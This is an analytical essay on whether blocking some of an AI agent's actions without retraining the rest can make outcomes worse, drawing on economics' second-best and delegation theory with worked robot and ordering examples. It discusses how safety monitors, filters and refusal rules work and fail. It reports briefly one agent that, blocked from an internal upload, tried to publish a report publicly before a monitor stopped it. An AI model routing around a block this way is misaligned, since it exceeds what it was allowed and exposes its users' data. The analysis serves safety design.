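# Whether blocking some AI actions without re-optimizing the rest can make behaviour worse

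## What it means to block an action, and what counts as worse

Developers often train an AI system for a task and later add something that stops it from taking certain actions. This may be a speed limiter on a robot, a checker between a coding assistant and the commands it issues, or a rule that a chatbot must decline some requests. The rest of the system's behaviour is left unchanged, so it is still suited to having the blocked actions available. As a result, the restricted system can perform worse than the developers expected, and even worse than it did before the restriction. The second-best theorem in economics addresses a related problem.

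### An agent and its reward

Most of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. A robot that delivers groceries can illustrate the terms. The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, including where it is, how much charge it has left and whether the traffic light is green. Its *actions* are the moves it can make. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose, such as ten points for a delivery and minus one for every minute on the road. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

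*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines a policy and the agent's goal in the standard way. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected return, J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

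Points and minutes are a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the *true objective*, which is everything the designers want, including that the robot hits nobody. The two can easily differ. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a hand-written reward may overlook a detail, and that the agent can then learn unsafe behaviour that scores well. Even with a correct reward, trained agents struggle in situations unlike those in their training. Developers block actions because of faults like these.

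### Four kinds of block

A *block*, in the general sense, is any rule or device that keeps some of the agent's actions from taking effect. With a block in place, the *proposed action*, which the policy selects, can differ from the *executed action*, which takes effect. Langlois and Everitt represent this difference with an additional function, which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s under the policy π. Without a block, that probability is π(a | s).

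A *filter*, which some authors call a shield, checks each action the policy proposes at run time and lets the acceptable ones through. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling the rest. The filter can replace a forbidden action with a permitted one that need not resemble it, such as a random permitted action or a fixed failsafe like braking. Or it can project the action onto the nearest permitted one, so that a robot whose policy proposes 6 km/h under a 4 km/h limit drives at 4 km/h.

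An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and divides the rest by their sum. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe its usual role in strategy games, where it removes moves that the rules do not allow, such as walking into a wall. Terms vary, and Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, define a "shield" by the same formula, with a default policy for states where no action is permitted.

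The method of blocking an action affects what the robot does instead, even when the forbidden action is the same. Suppose that at a kerb the robot's policy crosses at once with probability 0.70, follows the road to a signalled crossing with probability 0.25, and waits with probability 0.05. The developers then forbid crossing at once. Under a mask, the robot waits about 17% of the time. With a filter that substitutes a random permitted action, it waits 40% of the time, and with a filter that uses waiting as its failsafe, 75%. The robot rarely waited in training, and the designers may never have closely examined how waiting affects other people.

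A robot can cause harm by stopping. In October 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship Technologies' delivery robots because robots waiting to cross the street occupied the curb ramps that wheelchair users need, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, writes on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism that a motionless robot on the ramp left her sitting in the road as the traffic light turned green. The university resumed the tests after Starship changed its software, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Whatever made that robot wait, stopping had consequences, so a filter that replaces a blocked action with "stop" is still selecting an action that can cause harm.

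A *monitor with a veto* also intervenes between proposal and execution, but it often supplies no substitute for the action it blocks, so the agent has to find one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a widely used example. A classifier reads each command the company's coding agent proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking a person for approval. Google's documentation for models that operate a computer screen leaves the step after a block to the application, which may send the model some other feedback or end the session.

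A *refusal rule* is part of the policy. Developers train or instruct the model to decline certain requests, and if the rule works, the model never proposes the forbidden action. The refusal is then the substitute action. Developers can combine refusal rules with a separate check on proposed actions. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use came with a service that reviewed every proposed action, and that developers could also write instructions against particular ones, such as bypassing CAPTCHAs or controlling medical devices.

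All four can block harmless actions, which is called *over-blocking*. Krasowski and colleagues define the actions that a checker can verify as safe as a subset of the safe actions, so a cautious checker rejects some harmless ones. Shperberg and colleagues add that an error in a shield may rule out the best action.

### Who chooses what happens instead

The effect of blocking an action depends heavily on what replaces it, as in this invented example. A robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each minute it takes. The depot and the customer are on opposite sides of a road. The robot can drive 2 minutes to an unmarked crossing place and reach the door 2 minutes later, or it can take a 7-minute route through a signalled crossing. In training, it learns to cross at the unmarked place, for a return of 6. The designers then decide that unmarked crossings are too dangerous and forbid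 them.

Suppose they leave the policy fixed and let a filter pick the substitute, with stopping as the failsafe. The robot drives to the kerb as before, and the filter stops it each time it tries to cross, until staff collect it 20 minutes later. It has spent 22 minutes and delivered nothing, for a return of −22.

Suppose instead that the agent picks its own next-best action. When it reaches the same kerb, crossing there is blocked, so it takes the best remaining option, a 9-minute detour through the signalled crossing. The delivery takes 11 minutes and the return is −1.

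Alternatively, the developers can retrain the agent with the block in place. It learns that the kerb is now a poor place to be, so it heads for the signal from the start and earns 3. *Re-optimizing* means adjusting the agent's other choices to suit the block. Here, retraining changed the agent's turn out of the depot, although the block applied only to the crossing.

The formula for Q-learning, a common training method, shows which estimates become outdated when developers skip this step. The method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action in each state, and moves it towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues point out that when a mask is present during training, the maximum covers only permitted actions. If developers add the block after training (a *post-hoc block*),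 the stored estimates still use the maximum over all actions, including blocked ones. The robot's estimate for "drive to the kerb" therefore still includes the value of a crossing that it can no longer make.

Training an AI with a block in place does not always re-optimize its policy for that block. Langlois and Everitt proved that algorithms that take the maximum over all actions learn the policy that would be best without the block, even though the block overrides actions throughout training.

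The engineering literature makes similar distinctions. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between filters that developers switch on only at deployment, filters that run during training, and training that also teaches the policy to propose safe actions unprompted. *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many moving parts, trains the task policy with the filter running so that the policy can adapt to the interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such training reaches the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and is least-restrictive, meaning it intervenes only when an action would make later failure unavoidable.

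Researchers have studied the retrained agent far more than the agent with a post-hoc block. Krasowski and colleagues tabulate 21 general-purpose methods and mark one as used at deployment only, though this count partly reflects their search for methods that keep the learning process itself safe. A filter added to a finished system can still guarantee that only actions it has verified as safe take effect, because that depends on the filter and not on the policy's training. It has no such guarantee of good performance, because the proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* covers agents trained with the filter in place.

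### Worse than what, and by which measure

The robot's four arrangements score quite differently depending on the measure used. In the table, the true objective is the agent's reward minus 5 points for the risk of each unmarked crossing and minus 3 points if the robot sits on a curb ramp.

| Arrangement | Agent's reward | Unmarked crossings | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 6 | 1 | 1 |
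| Fixed policy, filter stops the robot | −22 | 0 | −25 |
| Agent picks its next-best action | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent retrained with the block | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The block lowers the agent's own reward in every row, but this is not evidence against blocking, because that reward does not include the danger. All three blocked arrangements score perfectly on the specific harm that the block targets, so that measure cannot distinguish them. The true objective includes both the lost time and the danger. On that measure, the post-hoc block is worse than no block, whichever way the substitute arises, while the same block with retraining is better than no block.

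Whether blocking makes things worse depends on how bad the forbidden action was. If h is the harm done by an unmarked crossing, the unblocked robot scores 6 − h. Blocking the crossing and retraining the robot scores better than leaving it unblocked when h is above 3, but blocking it and letting the robot take its next-best choice does so only when h is above 7. Between 3 and 7, the same rule helps with retraining and hurts without it. Below 3, the designers should not have forbidden the crossing.

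A post-hoc block can be compared with no block or with a block plus retraining, and people who argue about blocks often switch between the two comparisons. The first shows whether a developer should turn the block on today, and the second shows how much performance is lost by skipping the retraining. With h at 10, the robot scores −4 unblocked, −1 with a next-best choice and 3 after retraining. Retraining would gain 4 points over the post-hoc block, but that doesn't show that the block does harm, since it still scores 3 points better than no block.

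Bista advises recording reward and safety cost separately and never judging a safe-learning system by its final reward alone. That helps, but a safety cost covers only the harms that somebody thought to list. The 3 points for the obstructed ramp appear in neither of the table's first two columns.

Published figures also differ in whether they measure the targeted harm or something closer to the true objective. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands, one of which was plainly dangerous. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures measure the targeted harm, because they count the commands stopped but not what an agent does next. The company also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of those under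 the classifier, against 6.3% of those under manual approval. This comes closer to the true objective because it counts whatever the agent ended up doing, though the sessions were a flagged sample from a period when users still had to opt in to the classifier. Both results compare an automatic monitor with a human one, but neither includes a comparison with no monitor or with an agent retrained to work under one.

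### Why a perfect optimizer gains nothing from fewer options

Let A be a set of options, B a smaller set inside it, and u(x) the true value of option x. The best option in B is also in A, so the maximum of u over B cannot exceed the maximum over A. The same holds for long sequences of choices. Every policy that uses only permitted actions was already available before the block, so the best permitted policy can at most equal the best policy overall, and it does so if the best actions all remain permitted. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) starts from this fact, treating the optimum over the full set of actions as the ceiling, and derives a bound on how far below it a restricted agent must fall.

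Economists have long used the same principle. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who consider a set of options at least as good as any of its subsets. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe the standard decision-maker as judging a set by its best option, so extra options do no harm.

The conclusion holds only if the agent has the right objective and optimizes it without error or effort. Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* gives an example in which the second condition fails. A chess program whose only legal move was the winning one would be invincible with one line of code, because whoever wrote the list of legal moves would have done the optimizing. The argument also assumes that nobody else reacts to the agent merely having an option. For example, a negotiator who visibly cannot go above a certain price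 may get a better deal than one who can.

Apart from such strategic effects, a block can help only if the objective or the optimization is faulty. Developers want to block actions in systems with these faults, so this is no reason to reject blocks, but their benefit depends on the particular fault.

In the limiting case of Gul and Pesendorfer's model of human temptation, a person always gives in and picks the option that ranks highest on an urge v, while u measures how good the outcome is. If v is instead the proxy objective and u the true objective, the model describes an agent that optimizes the wrong objective well. Removing the option that ranks highest on v helps if the next option has a higher u and hurts if it has a lower u, but v alone is not enough to determine which will happen.

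Anthropic reports a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive. The agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but a monitor stopped it. A technical failure had removed the agent's first option, but a block on internal uploads with no rule about public sites would have left it with the same alternative.

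## Economic theory: second best and piecemeal reform

Blocking an AI action removes one fault from a system that may have several. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they asked whether a government that cannot fix every fault in an economy should fix the ones it can. Most had assumed that it should. Standard theory listed conditions for an efficient economy, such as that the price of every good should equal its *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit. Meeting more of these conditions seemed bound to bring an economy closer to the ideal.

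In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that removing one distortion need not improve welfare if others remain. According to a recollection quoted in Gradoz's *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (2025), Lancaster had in mind an economy with three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that the government cannot control, and a monopoly whose price the government sets. He found that the regulated price should generally be above marginal cost, rather than equal to it as textbooks would advise. The uncontrolled monopoly overcharges, so customers already buy too little of its product, and if they can switch between the two firms, a low regulated price makes them buy even less of it.

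### The theorem in symbols

The proof does not depend on markets. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets it out as a fact about maximizing any function. Let x₁, …, xₙ be quantities that a planner can choose. F(x₁, …, xₙ) is the value of a choice, and G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 is a resource constraint, so that more of one quantity means less of another. Write Fᵢ for the extra value from a little more of xᵢ, and Gᵢ for the extra resources it uses up. At the best point, Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every quantity, where λ is the value of one more unit of resources. Dividing by the same equation for quantity n removes λ:

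Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

If a kilo of apples is worth twice as much as a kilo of pears but takes the same resources to grow, this condition fails, and the planner can gain by growing more apples and fewer pears.

Now suppose that something breaks the condition for quantity 1. A monopolist who always charges k times marginal cost would do it:

F₁ / Fₙ = k G₁ / Gₙ, where k ≠ 1

The planner has to maximize F under both constraints. The equation for each quantity becomes

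Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ

Here β and μ measure how much value the two constraints cost at the margin, and Hᵢ is the change in F₁/Fₙ − kG₁/Gₙ that results from a little more of xᵢ. Dividing by the equation for quantity n again gives

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ / Gₙ) × [1 + (μ/β)(Hᵢ/Gᵢ)] / [1 + (μ/β)(Hₙ/Gₙ)]

The old condition still holds only if the two square brackets are equal. If the distortion makes the best achievable outcome worse, μ is not zero, and the brackets are equal only when Hᵢ/Gᵢ = Hₙ/Gₙ. Nothing in the problem guarantees this equality. So once one condition fails, the best available arrangement usually violates the others too, even though the planner could still meet them.

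This happens because of the term Hᵢ, which contains the cross-derivatives of F and G. These measure how a change in xᵢ alters the marginal value or cost of quantities 1 and n. If more of xᵢ makes the distortion less damaging, that is an additional reason to have more of it, so the best amount differs from the best amount in an undistorted economy. If xᵢ and xⱼ have no effect on the marginal value or cost of quantities 1 and n, then Hᵢ and Hⱼ are both zero, and the equations reduce to the original condition, Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Gᵢ/Gⱼ. Economists call this kind of independence *separability*.

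### What the theorem does not prove

Lipsey and Lancaster proved that partial fixes come with no guarantee of improvement, which is a weaker claim than that they backfire. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey calls the result purely negative, in that it is a reason not to use the conditions of an ideal economy as a guide to partial reform. He denies that it is a reason to do nothing, and adds that if he believed this he would never have given policy advice to anyone.

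Whether a particular fix helps depends on the sizes of the faults involved. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example with three goods, here called bread, beer and wine. Bread is untaxed, beer carries a tax that the government cannot remove, and the government is considering abolishing the tax on wine. If all three goods matter equally to consumers and the beer tax is 10%, the best wine tax is about 4.6%. Abolishing the wine tax lowers welfare if it was below 9.6% and raises welfare if it was above. If the beer tax is 100%, the best wine tax is about 26%, and abolishing the wine tax lowers welfare if it was below 61%. The larger the fault that remains, the larger the other fault must be before removing it helps.

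Wiens adds a restriction that matters a great deal for blocks. The theorem assumes a constraint that distorts the *rate of exchange* between two quantities, whereas a block usually limits one quantity directly, for example x₁ ≤ c. If that limit replaces the monopolist's mark-up, the equation for quantity 1 becomes F₁ = βG₁ + μ, and the equation for every other quantity is still Fᵢ = βGᵢ. The conditions that relate the other quantities to one another therefore stay the same, although the amounts that satisfy them may change.

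He illustrates this with an imaginary society whose value is freedom (f) × equality (e) × security (s), where f + e²s² cannot exceed 1. In the ideal society he picks, freedom is 0.67 and equality and security are both 0.76. If circumstances limit equality to 0.6, freedom should stay at 0.67 and security should rise to 0.96. Because equality and security enter both formulas only as a product, the extra security makes up for the whole loss, and the society is as good as before. Without this re-optimization, security would stay at 0.76 and the society would lose 21% of its value, even though the limit on equality changes no optimality condition between freedom and security.

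When a developer blocks an action after a policy has been optimized, the policy still takes its other actions in the amounts that suited the situation before the block. This problem is simpler than the one the second-best theorem addresses, so the theorem, strictly read, is not quite the one the developer needs.

### A cap on one of two linked choices

An invented robot can make the size of this problem explicit. Let x be the speed at which it drives, in km/h, and let y be the speed that its delivery timetable assumes. The true value of the arrangement is

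V = −(x − y)² − 0.1(x − 10)² − hx

The (x − y)² term penalizes a mismatch between speed and timetable. The 0.1(x − 10)² term is a milder penalty for driving at any speed other than 10 km/h. Pedestrians suffer harm h for each km/h of speed, but the designers left this harm out of the training objective. The agent therefore minimizes only the two penalties and picks x = y = 10. Both penalties are then zero, and the true value is −10h.

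The developers now cap the speed at 4. If the timetable is still set for 10, the mismatch lowers the value by 36 and the slow driving lowers it by 3.6, while the harm falls to 4h. The true value is −39.6 − 4h, which is better than the −10h without the cap only if h exceeds 6.6. If the developers also reset the timetable to 4, the mismatch disappears and the value is −3.6 − 4h, so the cap is worthwhile whenever h exceeds 0.6.

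| Harm per km/h (h) | No cap | Cap at 4, timetable at 10 | Cap at 4, timetable at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3 | −40.8 | −4.8 |
| 3 | −30 | −51.6 | −15.6 |
| 10 | −100 | −79.6 | −43.6 |

When the harm here is between 0.6 and 6.6, the block is worthwhile only if the developers re-optimize the rest. The forbidden crossing also has such a range.

The best timetable follows the rule y = x both before and after the cap. A robot that had learned this rule would adjust its timetable without retraining, but one that had learned y = 10 would not. If the speed is always 10 during training, both give identical results, so nobody can tell from good training performance which one the robot has learned.

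How strict the cap is also matters. Let d be the amount by which the cap lowers the speed. With the old timetable, the cap loses 1.1d² and gains hd, so it helps only if d is less than h/1.1. With a new timetable, the loss is only 0.1d². At h = 3, the cap of 4 makes the outcome worse under the old timetable, but a cap of 9 improves it slightly, from −30 to −28.1. At h = 1, the best cap for a fixed timetable is about 9.5, which gains 0.23. If the timetable can change too, the best cap is 5, which gains 2.5, eleven times as much. In this example, developers who can't re-optimize should block much less than developers who can.

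These results all come from the mismatch term. If its weight were a instead of 1, the cap of 4 would help when h is above 0.6 with a new timetable, and when h is above 0.6 + 6a with the old one. As a shrinks to zero, speed and timetable become separable, and keeping the old timetable does no harm.

### Conditions under which partial reform works

After 1956, economists looked for cases in which a government could safely reform one part of an economy. One obvious candidate was separability. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in articles of 1965 and 1967 that if one group of markets does not interact with the distorted ones, a planner can apply the usual rules there and ignore the distortion. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, accepts the logic but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. The requirements are severe because people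 would have to spend the same total amount on a good whatever its price, and its value to them could not depend on anything else they consumed.

A more ambitious reform shrinks every distortion by the same proportion. Foster and Sonnenschein (1970), in *Price Distortion and Economic Welfare*, asked when larger taxes and subsidies lower welfare in an economy with any number of goods and a single consumer. Bergstrom (1996), in *Comment on The Welfare Loss from Price Distortion*, summarizes their result as showing that reducing all price distortions proportionally raises welfare fairly generally in such an economy. Assuming a single consumer avoids having to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Foster and Sonnenschein also needed the taxes to determine a unique pattern of consumption, which they found required stringent conditions.

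The robot example shows why changing everything together is safer. At h = 1, the best speed and timetable are both 5. Moving both halfway there, from 10 to 7.5, improves the true value from −10 to about −8.1. Moving only the speed to 7.5 and leaving the timetable at 10 worsens it to about −14.4. V is concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction, so any step straight towards its peak raises its value. A step in only one coordinate may lower it. The proportional rule therefore applies to coordinated reform and gives little support to a block that changes one choice and freezes the rest.

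A rule that starts with the worst distortion is closer to what a block does. Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, considered a small country in which tariffs are the only distortions. He proved that lowering the highest tariff to the level of the second highest raises welfare under three conditions:

- There are no inferior goods, which are goods that people buy less of as they grow richer.
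- The good with the highest tariff is a substitute for every other good, in both consumption and production.
- Goods that the country does not trade are also substitutes for every other good.

Kreickemeier and Raimondos-Møller (2006) call this the concertina rule, because repeating it squeezes the range of tariffs from the top.

An example that Lipsey takes from the 1956 paper shows the need for substitutes. A country produces wheat and imports tea and sugar. The tariff on sugar is fixed, so people buy too little sugar and too much wheat. If tea is a substitute for both, the best tariff on tea lies between zero and the sugar tariff. If people take sugar in their tea, the best policy is to subsidize tea, since cheaper tea encourages them to buy more sugar. If people have tea with bread, the tariff on tea should be higher than the one on sugar, to discourage the excessive consumption of wheat.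 In that last case, if the tea tariff were only slightly above the sugar tariff, cutting it would lower welfare, even though it was the country's highest tariff.

Lipsey also rejects the rule that two small distortions are better than one large one. He compares a 50% tariff on both imports with a 100% tariff on one of them and ranks the single tariff higher, but the welfare formula in the same article gives the opposite ranking. By that formula, the single tariff is better only when the paired tariffs exceed roughly 800%, so the rule has exceptions in this model, but only at extreme tariffs.

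Another argument supports small corrective policies. The gain from such a policy is proportional to its size, while the loss from the new distortion it introduces is proportional to the square of its size, so the gain is larger when the policy is small enough. This is why the mild cap of 9 helped the robot when the strict cap of 4 did not. Lipsey objects that the argument applies only where the new distortion starts from zero, and that few real markets are free of distortion. The same problem would arise in the robot example if the timetable had assumed 12 km/h while the robot drove at 10. Slowing the robot would then widen an existing mismatch, and even the smallest reduction in speed would help only if h exceeded 4.

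In a 1971 article that Lipsey discusses, Arnold Harberger argued that an economist studying a small policy change can keep the analysis manageable by counting only the activities that are already distorted and that the change affects. A small shift in an undistorted activity barely changes welfare, because its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost. Harberger thought that few activities would meet both conditions. Lipsey thinks that close to 100% of activities are distorted, and that the number a given policy affects has to be established case by case. They disagree more about the facts of economies than about the method, which is reasonable for small changes.

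Some parts of an economy should stay efficient even when other parts cannot. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed this in 1971 for a government that must raise money through taxes on goods and can set each tax separately. The taxes distort what consumers buy, but production should still be efficient, because any output that firms gain by eliminating waste can go to consumers. Hammond (2000), in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*, extends the result to more realistic consumers. He describes the constraint in the 1956 paper as ad hoc, and derives the limits on policy from what governments cannot know about individuals. His theorem requires the government to expand every consumer's budget suitably as it makes production more efficient. Closing a wasteful factory without doing so can leave its shareholders poorer. Here too, the reform is guaranteed to help only when combined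 with an adjustment elsewhere.

### Acting without knowing the interactions

Governments rarely know which goods are substitutes for which, and finding out is expensive. In *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1977) argues that planners should keep to the ideal condition in a market when they know too little to tell which way to depart from it. He calls this situation "informational poverty".

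Let t be the departure from the ideal condition in one market, such as a tax on a good that would be untaxed in an ideal economy. If the rest of the economy is ideal, value is highest at t = 0 and falls increasingly steeply on either side. A distortion elsewhere moves the peak to some other point b. Suppose that value is −(t − b)² and that b is equally likely to be +δ or −δ. The expected value is then −t² − δ². The planner cannot change δ², and any nonzero t adds a loss of t², so t = 0 is the best choice.

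Lipsey made two main objections. In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, he points out that Ng begins with an economy that is ideal everywhere and then disturbs it, whereas any real government starts with some existing tax, usually not the ideal one. If the government has no idea whether to raise or lower that tax, the same algebra implies that it should leave the tax alone, so on this view Ng's argument supports the status quo.

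He also doubts that value always falls more and more steeply. If it did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. But people would stop buying peanuts and further increases would make no difference, so the curve must flatten at some point. On the flatter part, a lucky guess gains more than an unlucky one loses, so the case for staying put no longer holds.

Ng does not accept this. In *Theory of Third Best*, he maintains that useful rules for partial reform are possible, and that he never meant to refute the second-best theorem. Lipsey reports his example of a factory that emits smoke. Ng argues that the government should tax the factory by the amount of the estimated damage, even though it knows nothing about the complicated links with distortions elsewhere. Lipsey replies that he would tax the factory too, but that this is not a case of informational poverty,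 because the government knows that the smoke does harm and so knows which way to move. In their *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct. Lipsey still holds that Ng's main proposition applies only where the ideal condition is already in force, while Ng holds that it applies whether or not it is.

Ng and Lipsey disagree largely because they make different assumptions about where the best setting is likely to be. If the value of a setting t is −(t − b)² and b is uncertain, the best choice of t is the expected value of b. Ng's planner thinks b is as likely to be above the ideal setting as below it, and so moves to the ideal setting. Lipsey's planner thinks the same about the current setting, and so stays there. A planner who knew nothing would have no reason to hold either belief. Lipsey's own results sometimes give a reason to reject both.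 If all goods are substitutes and the others are taxed, the best tax on the remaining good lies between the lowest and highest of those taxes, so the planner should expect it to be above zero.

The current setting of a trained AI system does give its developer some information. Training has tuned the system's choices to one another, so there is reason to expect that a large change to one of them will reduce performance. But training could not account for a harm that was missing from the objective, so there is no reason to think that the current amount of that harm is about right. Like the government with the smoking factory, a developer who knows that an action is harmful knows that it should be reduced, but not by how much. In the robot example, that knowledge justified a slight cap but not a strict one.

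### How far the analogy with AI goes

The theory's account of interactions applies most directly to AI. A robot's timetable depends on its speed in the same mathematical sense that the demand for sugar depends on the price of tea. Separability also applies, and developers can check for it. If an agent that summarizes documents almost never needs to delete files, little of its other behaviour will depend on deletion, and forbidding it should do little harm. If an agent's whole way of working relies on uploading results to a particular drive, a ban on uploads will affect many of its other choices.

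The broken exchange rate in the original theorem also has a close counterpart in the proxy objective, rather than in the block. Suppose a proxy weights each unit of safety at half its true value and everything else correctly. An agent that maximizes it will stop adding safety when F₁/Fₙ = 2G₁/Gₙ, which is the monopolist's constraint with k = 2. If the developers cannot correct that weight, the best weights for the other terms are in general no longer their true values. Partly repairing a reward function by correcting another of its errors may therefore make behaviour worse, even if no actions are blocked.

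A fixed AI policy has no counterpart to market equilibrium. When a government taxes beer, the prices of other drinks change, and brewers, shops and drinkers adjust without instructions. Economists study where the economy settles afterwards. A fixed AI policy receives no price signals. It may respond to a block it can observe, but only in ways it happened to acquire in training. It can therefore do worse than an economy, where people at least look for a way round the obstacle. An agent that also looks for a way round will choose one by its proxy objective, which is the subject of delegation theory.

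Hatta's conditions are difficult to translate for the same reason. They concern substitutes in production and consumption, and the effects of income on demand. An AI agent has no income, so the term "inferior good" does not apply to it. Even the rule of starting with the highest tariff requires a common scale, which tariffs have because they are all percentages. A developer choosing between blocking file deletion and blocking medical advice has no such scale. Lipsey makes a similar complaint about proportional reform within economics, asking how anyone would measure an equal reduction in monopoly power, missing information and pollution.

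The theorem's calculus also requires quantities that can change by small amounts. Many blocks forbid an action outright, so the argument for small doses does not apply to them. Sometimes a developer can make a block more gradual, for instance by first blocking only the actions that a classifier rates as most dangerous and then slowly lowering the threshold.

A filter that replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one can also miss the best permitted one. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, imagines a quantity whose ideal value is 7 when only values below 6 are possible. The best remaining value may be 2. This can happen even when the quantity is separable from everything else, so separability means that the other choices need not change, but not that the nearest substitute is a good one. Schwarz thinks that staying close to the ideal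 is still defensible when closeness is measured in things that are good in themselves, where more is always better. This defence does not apply to speeds, routes and commands, which are not good in themselves.

Lipsey is pessimistic about finding the second-best optimum because of features of economies that AI systems mostly lack. He lists nine classes of distortion, from monopoly to missing markets, and notes that no model includes them all. He is more hopeful about narrow tasks with a clear objective, such as cutting emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost, because economists can check their predictions against measurements. A developer's task is often narrow in this way. Governments usually learn the effects of a partial ban from field studies done after it starts. Before deploying a robot, a developer can run it on the same simulated streets with no cap, with a cap and the old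 timetable, and with a cap and a new timetable, and compare the results.

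## Economic theory: agents that choose their next-best option

When a blocked agent looks for another way to do its task, it chooses by the same objective as before. Economists call the human version *delegation*. A *principal*, such as an employer or a regulator, leaves a decision to an *agent* who knows more about the situation but has somewhat different preferences. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well and can only decide which actions to permit. The agent then picks the permitted action it prefers.

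### Caps and gaps

As Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*, Bengt Holmstrom introduced this problem in 1977. He proved that in a simple case the principal should permit an unbroken range of actions. A hypothetical shop that uses an AI system to order stock fits his assumptions. Demand is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the system can predict it. The shop's loss is the squared difference between the order and demand. The system's training penalized empty shelves too heavily, so it always aims to order 0.2 more than demand.

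With no limit, every order is 0.2 too large and the mean loss is 0.2² = 0.04. That is still better than ignoring the system and always ordering 0.5, which gives a mean loss of 0.083.

If the shop forbids orders above 0.8, nothing changes when demand is below 0.6. When demand is higher, the system orders 0.8, which is at most 0.2 from the right amount and often closer. The mean loss falls to 0.0293.

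Suppose instead that the shop forbids only orders between 0.4 and 0.8. A system that would have ordered 0.5 now orders 0.4, and one that would have ordered 0.7 now orders 0.8. The mean loss rises to 0.0453, which is worse than having no rule.

To see why, let e be the amount by which a rule changes an order. The loss on that order becomes

(0.2 + e)² = 0.04 + 0.4e + e²

The e² term makes the result worse whichever way the order moves. The 0.4e term improves it only if the order moves down, against the system's bias. A cap moves orders only down. Averaged over all levels of demand, the cap at 0.8 gains 0.032 from the 0.4e term and loses 0.021 from the e² term. A gap moves half of the affected orders down and half up, so the 0.4e term averages zero. The e² term remains, and for a gap of width w it produces an average loss of w³/12, whatever the size of the bias.

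| Rule | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0400 |
| Cap at 0.8 | 0.0293 |
| Cap at 0.6 | 0.0400 |
| Cap at 0.5 | 0.0563 |
| Gap from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.0453 |
| Cap at 0.8 that overlooks orders of exactly 1.2 | 0.0453 |

The best cap equals the average demand in the cases where the cap applies. Ball and Gao state this condition for a more general model. Here the cap at 0.8 applies when demand is between 0.6 and 1, which averages 0.8. A cap at 0.6 wastes so much of the system's knowledge that it is no better than having no cap, and a stricter cap is worse than none.

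The last row matters most for software. A developer may intend to cap orders at 1, the best cap, but forget to block 1.2. The system then orders 1.2 whenever it would have ordered more than 1, and the result is worse than having no rule.

A developer who knows the direction of the agent's bias but not its size can also use a loose cap with little risk. If the agent had no bias, the cap at 0.8 would add only 0.003 to the mean loss. If its bias were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same cap would still cut the mean loss from 0.16 to 0.088.

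### When a gap is the better rule

Gaps can sometimes help. In the shop, each order that the gap pushes down improves the outcome by 0.027 on average, and each one that it pushes up worsens it by 0.053. The gap would help if downward moves were more than twice as common as upward ones, which could happen if demand were usually near the bottom of the affected range. Ball and Gao give the general condition for a constant bias b, which is that an unbroken range is best if the probability density of the state never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b.

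How the two parties disagree also matters. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that if the agent's bias changes strongly with the state, the principal may do best to permit just two actions. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best permitted set for a wider class of cases and found that an unbroken range is optimal when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

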